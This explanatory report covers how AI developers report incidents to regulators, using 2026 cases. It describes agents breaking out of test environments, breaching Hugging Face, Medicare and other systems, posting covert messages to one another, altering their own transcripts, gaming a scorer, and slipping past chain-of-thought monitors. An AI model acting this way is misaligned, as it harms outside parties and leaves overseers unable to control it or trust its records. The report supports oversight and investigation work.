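# Reporting AI incidents to regulators: logs, transcripts and operational failures in AI development

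## What an AI incident report contains and who receives it

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside a company that one of its AI systems has failed or has acted in a way nobody intended. The recipient may be a government, the people affected, or the public. Outsiders often see when a product fails in use, but when a system fails during training, testing or internal use, usually only the developer has the evidence, in records on its own servers. Everyone else then depends on what the developer finds and reports.

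A small case from 2026 shows how a developer decides whom to tell about an incident and what to publish. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July this test led to a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) recounts that the model landed on a public website that collects information about unsolved killings for the city's police, and filled in the form as someone who might know about the case. After finding the record of the run, Anthropic notified the police and briefed the White House on this and other cases that involved government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in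 our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, names none of the organisations involved, because they had asked not to be named and the company did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems.

### The records behind a report

An incident report is an account of a failure, given to an authority, an affected party or the public. In a case like the Philadelphia one, the report is based on the record of an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools (here a web browser) and acts over many steps with little supervision. A log is a machine record of what a system did and when. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, with its inputs, actions and outputs. It sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. The entries below are invented to illustrate a run like the one in Philadelphia.

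| Record | Invented entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 14:02:11, run 8841, form sent to tips.example, accepted | An agent sent data to a live website at a known second. The content and the reason remain unknown. |
| Transcript | Instruction: invent a typical task for this page and do it. Page: a form for tips on unsolved crimes. Action: enters "I saw a man leave by the back door", presses Submit. | The instruction did not mention a tip. The agent made up the witness statement, and no safeguard stood between it and the live form. |
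| Chain of thought | "This looks like a sample page. A realistic tip will complete the task." | The stated ground for going ahead, which may not be what drove the action. |

If a network filter had blocked the outgoing form, the log would contain a refused connection and the police would have received nothing. The run would count as a near miss, which is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one.

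A useful report has to support a root-cause analysis, an inquiry into why the failure happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of cause. Some lie in the system, such as its training data, its standing instructions or the software around the model. Others lie in the context, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too much access or a misleading page. The third kind is what the paper calls cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misreads something or chooses badly. The term covers observable mistakes and doesn't assume that an agent has a mind like a person's. All three kinds could apply at once in the invented run, where the testers set a loose task and gave the agent a browser that could reach live sites, and the agent mistook a police form for a sample.

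Much of the evidence is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose including only part of it in the report. The report should give the exact version of the model and system, links to public documentation, a description of the tools, and the relevant parts of the transcript, with sensitive passages redacted. The developer should keep the rest (complete inputs and outputs, timestamps, and a history of changes to the model) and give it to investigators who ask.

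*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to propose a longer list for cases where an attacker has compromised an agent. The list also includes every read and write to the agent's memory, who delegated which task to whom, and how much autonomy the agent had in practice compared with what its designers intended. The paper also separates what a company logs from what it discloses, and gives a reason besides privacy. If reports are compulsory, an attacker could provoke an incident just to make a company disclose confidential information.

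How long a company keeps its records matters as much as what they contain. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's logging rules set a minimum of six months, and that a slow compromise may come to light only after that. Incidents that involve no attacker can also surface late. In August 2026 Anthropic found a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. They recorded a break-in to outside systems in January, which Anthropic would not have found if it had deleted its records after six months.

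The chain of thought needs the most caution. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the instructions told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic largely accepted this description and called the case, and two others like it, closer to operational failures.

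On 9 September Anthropic revised that judgment. Its researchers had re-run the model from chosen points in the transcript with the evidence edited, and found that stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed what the model did until the proof was unambiguous, when it stopped. The company concluded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed. It also found that one of its automated monitors, which reads chains of thought, would have missed the case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An incident report that explains a model's conduct by quoting its reasoning can therefore get the cause wrong even if every quotation is accurate.

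### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Whether an event counts as an "incident" depends on the definition used. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI rules borrow, requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Anthropic judged that the cases it disclosed in October had minimal real-world impact, so several of them might be only hazards under the OECD's definition.

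US federal agencies took a different approach in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator had set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or for human oversight. The full term is "SI control incident", since the administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence". The incident need not harm an outsider. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control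 incident.

Under the older federal definition, a cybersecurity incident is an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. The idea of AI as the source was fairly new to this guidance. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, matched the working definition of an incident to cases where the AI is the victim or target.

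The PyPI upload was both, because an agent went beyond the simulation its operator had described and compromised other people's computers in doing so. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that was only a control incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live site and submitted the real form instead. This led to 20 visa applications over May and August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

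How an incident is categorized can determine whether it must be reported. A rule about cybersecurity incidents clearly covers the PyPI upload. It covers the visa forms only if someone argues that they broke an acceptable-use policy, and a company deciding whether to report could just as easily argue that they didn't. The guidance gives other examples outside computer security, such as agents that move machinery or money without authority. Statutes add their own reporting triggers, which are a "critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois and a "serious incident" in the EU.

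### Reporting, sharing and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three activities that policy discussions often conflate. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, in all directions and usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it normally goes one way. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it in real time, and is done mostly by the developer's own staff. In the Philadelphia case, stopping the test would be response, notifying a federal agency would be reporting, and warning other laboratories that tests on random web pages can reach live police forms would be information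 sharing.

The Forum uses "reporting" to mean only notices to government. The word is commonly used more broadly, and NIST, NSA and CISA group coordination with affected parties, notice to government and publication under the heading "Report".

The Forum is an industry body whose members, as of May 2026, were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A reporting duty would fall on these companies, so they have a stake in the Forum's main recommendation, that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing. The Forum argues that broad mandatory triggers would overwhelm regulators with minor reports and discourage companies from speaking freely to one another. Both dangers are real, but a regulator outside the voluntary channel would see none of the material shared there. In May 2026 the Forum's own channel was still a pilot among the six members, and exchange with governments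 was planned for later. Its sharing agreement of March 2025 covers vulnerabilities in models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities, which include model autonomy. An agent that files the wrong form does not fit any of these categories well. Hoefer makes the opposite case, arguing that a collection of near misses can show what nearly fails again and again, whereas an accident is evidence of one failure. The federal guidance of October invites companies to send near misses to the government too, though it cannot compel them.

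### Who receives a report, and for what

The contents of a report should depend on how its recipient will use it. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues this for cybersecurity, where governments mostly set deadlines and forms before working out which decisions the information should support. By the US government's count, 22 federal agencies have cyber reporting requirements, and only three accept another agency's form.

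Affected parties need the least detail and need it soonest. A police department that knows a tip is false can drop it before a detective spends a week on it. The owners of the 15 systems that installed the PyPI package needed its name so they could remove it and change their passwords. Affected parties have no use for the model's reasoning at that stage.

A regulator can compare reports across companies, which no single company can do. With enough reports, the regulator can see which safeguards fail repeatedly, warn other companies, and distinguish new types of failure from those that ordinary security practice already handles. These comparisons require common definitions and comparable fields more than long narratives.

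Other developers can use a report to build tests for their own models. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic built an evaluation inspired by part of the attack and ran its own models on it. To build such tests, developers need technical details, including the misconfiguration involved and the steps the agent took.

Independent investigators need the transcripts themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the break-ins and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the set its first search had missed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a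 complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms exist.

Publishing an incident report makes it available to everyone else. Researchers can check the company's interpretation, and Anthropic released the full transcript of the PyPI case so that they could. Insurers can learn which controls reduce risk, and courts can learn which failures a developer should have foreseen. But as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what engineers knew and when is also useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

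### The three intervals

The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. Hoefer dates the event to 18 July and its detection to late September, nine or ten weeks later. Notice followed in early October, at most two weeks after detection, and publication on 9 October, about a week or less after notice. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report, so a legal deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened it.

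The volume of data explains part of the delay in finding an incident. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

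The time from detection to notice depends more on the company's own decisions, and it is the part of the delay that a reporting deadline can most directly control. Publication can reasonably wait while an affected organisation repairs a weakness or investigators work out what happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines, but Anthropic's account of 30 July supports the warning. The company later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis behind the claims it had to correct in September.

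## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach: what was disclosed, and who read the transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym and with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them instead exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data,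 and copied four private code repositories.

### Who knew, and when

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already notified law enforcement when it publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* adds that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agent was behind the attack. The FBI therefore learned of the breach from a victim that could not identify its attacker.

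Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the shorter summary OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. | That team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. | OpenAI's responders |
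| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuild it and tell its maker, JFrog, about the flaw involved. | OpenAI's security team; JFrog, about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure. | Law enforcement and the public, without the attacker's identity |
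| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. | No change |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation. | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe earlier activity, going back to May, at a security conference. | The public |
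| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. | The public |

The companies needed both sets of records to make the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

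OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach on the day it recognised the agents as its own, nine days after they first got in, and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which recounts a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay at roughly ten days. As with the false tip in Philadelphia, nearly all of the delay came before the company knew that it had harmed anyone.

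OpenAI had known for longer, however, that its agents were misbehaving. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders who investigated it saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This could have counted as a control incident under the October federal guidance. A reporting period that began with the first recognised control incident could have started in June or even May, whereas one that began with known harm to an outsider would have started on 20 July.

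OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why messages between agents mattered. Others in the company did, but the people who could have acted had not been told, and a legal duty to report would not by itself have ensured that they were. OpenAI has since said it is adding rules for when staff must escalate a model's misbehaviour and who may then decide to pause a run or notify affected parties.

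The technical report's section on the initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face and JFrog but mentions no notice to any government body, required or voluntary. US senator Blumenthal (2026) later wrote to OpenAI, on 9 September, giving it until 24 September to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182, TechSpot) describes a separate inquiry by a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley, who sent 16 questions with answers due by 1 October.

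### From seven bullet points to a technical report

For the first few weeks, Hugging Face published more about the breach than OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the two companies' accounts in late July, when Hugging Face had released 23 pages. Hugging Face could describe the agents' actions on its servers, about 17,600 over two and a half days, but could not explain why the agents took them, because their reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

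Pressure for those records began at once. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were calling for more detail and that OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report when its review was complete, but had given no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI the next day to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. The first substantial new information came on 5 August at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, where two OpenAI employees traced the origins of the breach to early May (Fortune, 2026). Their talk came about ten weeks after an internal team first noticed the activity.

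The technical report of 26 August is much more detailed. It describes the test environment, the earlier episodes in May and June, the attack itself, and what each of the two models did. It also covers a separate episode, ending on 19 July, in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It describes OpenAI's response and planned changes, and ends with a table of events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute. The table may be the most useful part for a regulator, because Hugging Face or JFrog could check many of its entries against their own logs.

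Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists what OpenAI's report left out. The report does not contain the prompt that researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates that a company can use unchanged or modify, so a reader cannot tell what OpenAI told its agents to do. The report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's report has specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. It also omits the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat.

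The missing prompt is the most serious of these gaps, because an ambiguous instruction is one of the first causes an investigator would want to rule out. METR's investigators partly fill this gap. They report that the instructions told agents to use only one intended method and warned that any other would fail, so a misunderstanding of the task is an unlikely cause. The missing messages matter less, because OpenAI's shorter summary quotes several of them, along with lines of reasoning. However, OpenAI chose the quotes, and nobody outside can see what surrounded them.

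OpenAI's technical report states that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim would be especially valuable to a regulator if someone could check it. But OpenAI also says that, for its review of the incident, it made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the system now in use had the same tuning, its success on this incident would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. METR published a related test on 22 October. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and they found a number of new vulnerabilities.

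### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who was on contract to METR. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It valued these API credits at roughly $400,000.

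The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the final day of the visit, they also received a much fuller copy of the board. In their first draft, sent on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing from it.

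On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind three of the 15 messages. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR had learned by then that OpenAI had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which can easily miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways.

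For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule and included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300, all with raw chains of thought. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the board's activity for that week. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

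A regulator could check a company's selection of transcripts against a second record, as the investigators could with the message board. OpenAI apparently chose the first 285 transcripts in good faith, but they covered less than a third of the activity. Without the message board, the investigators might have taken them for a complete record.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack, which early press accounts had described as a break-in at Hugging Face to steal the answers to the agents' exercises. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact with one another, and then spent days trying to make those answers look legitimate to an automatic scorer. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and penalise cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.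 Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' past attempts.

OpenAI's summary, published the same day, gives more weight to the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference affects what a company should fix. Developers could keep answers out of reach if agents were looking for them, but if agents were stuck on exercises that may have had no solution, developers should remove those exercises or give agents an acceptable way to stop. Considerable evidence supports the second explanation. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from 198 exercises, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR's figures on motive are weaker evidence because an AI model did the classification and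 the investigators had no time to check it closely.

The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, which ordinary server logs could not have shown. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and occasionally one held back. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting outside the group, but none that did. Some of these agents wrote that they had no obvious way to do so.

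### How far transcripts can be trusted

Three people could not read this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked passages by hand where they could.

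The AI analysis needed checking. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case the write-up did not make clear that the conduct it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that it lied in the analysis but was not confident of detecting a lie. METR still considered the work impossible in the available time without AI. A government inspector with the same files and a similar deadline would also have to choose between relying on AI and leaving the work unfinished.

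Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. None recorded the time of each action, so the investigators estimated times from clues in the text and checked 20 of the estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had also altered parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, so transcripts alone are not sufficient evidence. As far as METR could find, the alterations were small and conspicuous.

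Investigators need to compare the transcripts with other records, preferably ones the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's logs were useful for this, and the company's account of when it cut off the intruders agrees with what METR saw in the transcripts. The message board was a less secure check because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it possible but unlikely that the agents had changed some entries. In a post of 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

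### Scope and redaction

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July because agents first gained administrator control of the internal service on 26 June and last made a meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards of May and early June, and the days up to 19 July when agents went further into OpenAI's own systems.

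The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the exercises contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed on 28 July for such investigations, but the agreement left out other parts of that proposal. The investigators did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, its planned remedies or the extent of the damage.

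OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. When it did, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something was missing. In a redaction statement at the start of the report, METR says that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The statement was METR's to make, so METR could use it to warn the public about an important cut even if OpenAI would not let it describe what was removed.

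OpenAI set the tightest limit on publishing the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, citing intellectual property. They paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the research model, and some figures on the scale of the test. METR and OpenAI sent the text back and forth several times between 1 and 24 August. OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential matters, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

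### The dispute over independence

Critics thought these terms gave OpenAI too much control. Six days was very little time for an incident of this size, especially since the investigators had the nearly complete set of transcripts for only the last two. The excluded periods covered both the origin of the behaviour and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which some readers considered more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also set the dates, supplied the evidence and the AI model that read most of it, could remove non-public information from the published report, and could decline to invite anyone next time.

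Arnold and Llerena, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, Common Dreams reported. Several state attorneys general had shown interest, but the researchers believed no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information that METR and Redwood Research sought for their work.

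METR's report came out before most of this criticism, but it addresses much of it. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts they read were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI could cut text from what they published, but this did not limit what they could learn from the transcripts. OpenAI had planned a single visit, but it invited them back twice after they described the gaps in their data, each time with more material or more time to study it. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

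The report also defends the arrangement because of the incentives it creates. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, and if the experience proved too damaging, other companies might keep outsiders away from their next serious incident. METR acknowledges that it considered this risk while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, and that doing so influenced some judgment calls, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

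This reply deals well with the complaint about incomplete data, at least for the week of 7 to 13 July, because the investigators measured what they had and published the result. It does less to answer the complaint about control. An investigator who must consider whether a company will invite another investigation is under pressure that an official with legal powers would not feel, and METR was candid about being under this pressure. The limits on scope also matter more to a regulator than to a researcher, because a regulator would want to know why staff let the run continue on 27 June, who knew what in early July, and whether the new safeguards work. The public has only OpenAI's account of the first two, which METR did not see before publication and was not asked to verify. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

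### The access METR wants next time

METR had published its proposal for such investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had documented 44 cases across several major developers in a report in May, so it had reason to expect more.

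A full inquiry would examine what the agents did, but also whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. The table compares the access that METR considers necessary with what it had at OpenAI.

| Access METR asks for | What it had in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | It could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents. |
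| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | It had a little over 90% of message-board activity for one week, and one transcript from before 7 July. |
| Interviews with staff | It spoke in some depth with nine researchers. |
| Use AI classifiers to search training data, for example to count similar incidents | It had no such access, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. |
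| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | It had no such access, for the same reason. |

The research model was unavailable because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just helped to break into another company, but it prevented the most direct test of why the model had behaved as it did. By METR's account, OpenAI kept the model rather than deleting it, so supervised experiments may still be possible. A rule on preserving evidence would have to cover models as well as logs.

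Access to training data would let outsiders check OpenAI's explanation. The company reported that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried more often to probe the surrounding systems and sent each other more unauthorised messages. It said that training had reinforced the probing, and that the messaging probably began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. This is the kind of root-cause analysis METR calls for, but OpenAI carried it out on its own data and model.

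The Decoder reports that METR's proposal allows weeks or months for a full investigation, with a narrower first inquiry to give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a narrower inquiry and took about four weeks from agreement to publication.

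## How long companies took to report other incidents in 2026

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July breach on the day it recognised the agents as its own. It then searched older records and found that another of its agents had got into an Australian government system in June. It took about four weeks to tell the agency. The Australian case is the best documented of the incidents that came to light between late July and October 2026, because the government later released its correspondence. For several of the others, many dates are missing.

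### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and it operates a website where people can look up Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened there from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister responsible tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. An internal OpenAI agent, without the safeguards usual in public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. (In the United States it was still 18 June, the date that the prime minister, Anthony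 Albanese, has given.)

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, writing to an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, describes the email as five paragraphs signed "Best". The email named the affected page, described the weakness and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

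Staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and started to validate it on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered them. The breach was in the news by 24 September.

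OpenAI had at least one better way to reach the government than a public inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, when OpenAI's security team had already had the breach on file for weeks. Bot Mutiny reports Marles's statement that Altman did not mention the breach.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), conceding that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes his appearance as an admission that the company had botched its handling of the incident.

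Counting in Australian dates, 83 days passed between the breach and the email. About 54 of them, or two-thirds, passed before OpenAI had the incident on record. During the remaining 29, OpenAI could choose when to report. A reporting deadline that ran from detection could have removed most of those 29 days but none of the earlier 54. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government. That separate delay would be easier to fix, by giving companies one address, staffed around the clock, for such notices.

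### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic published an account of the PyPI upload and two other break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months. The public learned of it by 9 September, less than six weeks after Anthropic did. It is not known when Anthropic told the owners of the affected systems, so they may have heard before the public or at the same time.

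The missed transcripts also affect how far regulators can rely on a company's reassurances. At the hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic told the committee that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That may well be right, but Anthropic's first search for break-ins had also seemed complete in July. A regulator who receives such a statement needs to know which records the company searched, over what period and how.

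Fewer dates are known for Google's case than for any other company's. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Gemini, Google's family of models, had hacked three companies, which the newspaper called the first known breakout by Google's AI. Google confirmed that the model had entered real companies' systems during tests. It is not known when this happened, when Google noticed, or when Google told the three companies or any government. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether Google was slow to check for the intrusions or slow to report them.

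### The visa forms and the false tip

The visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, both of which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, involved much less technical skill. Nearly all of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic detected the tip.

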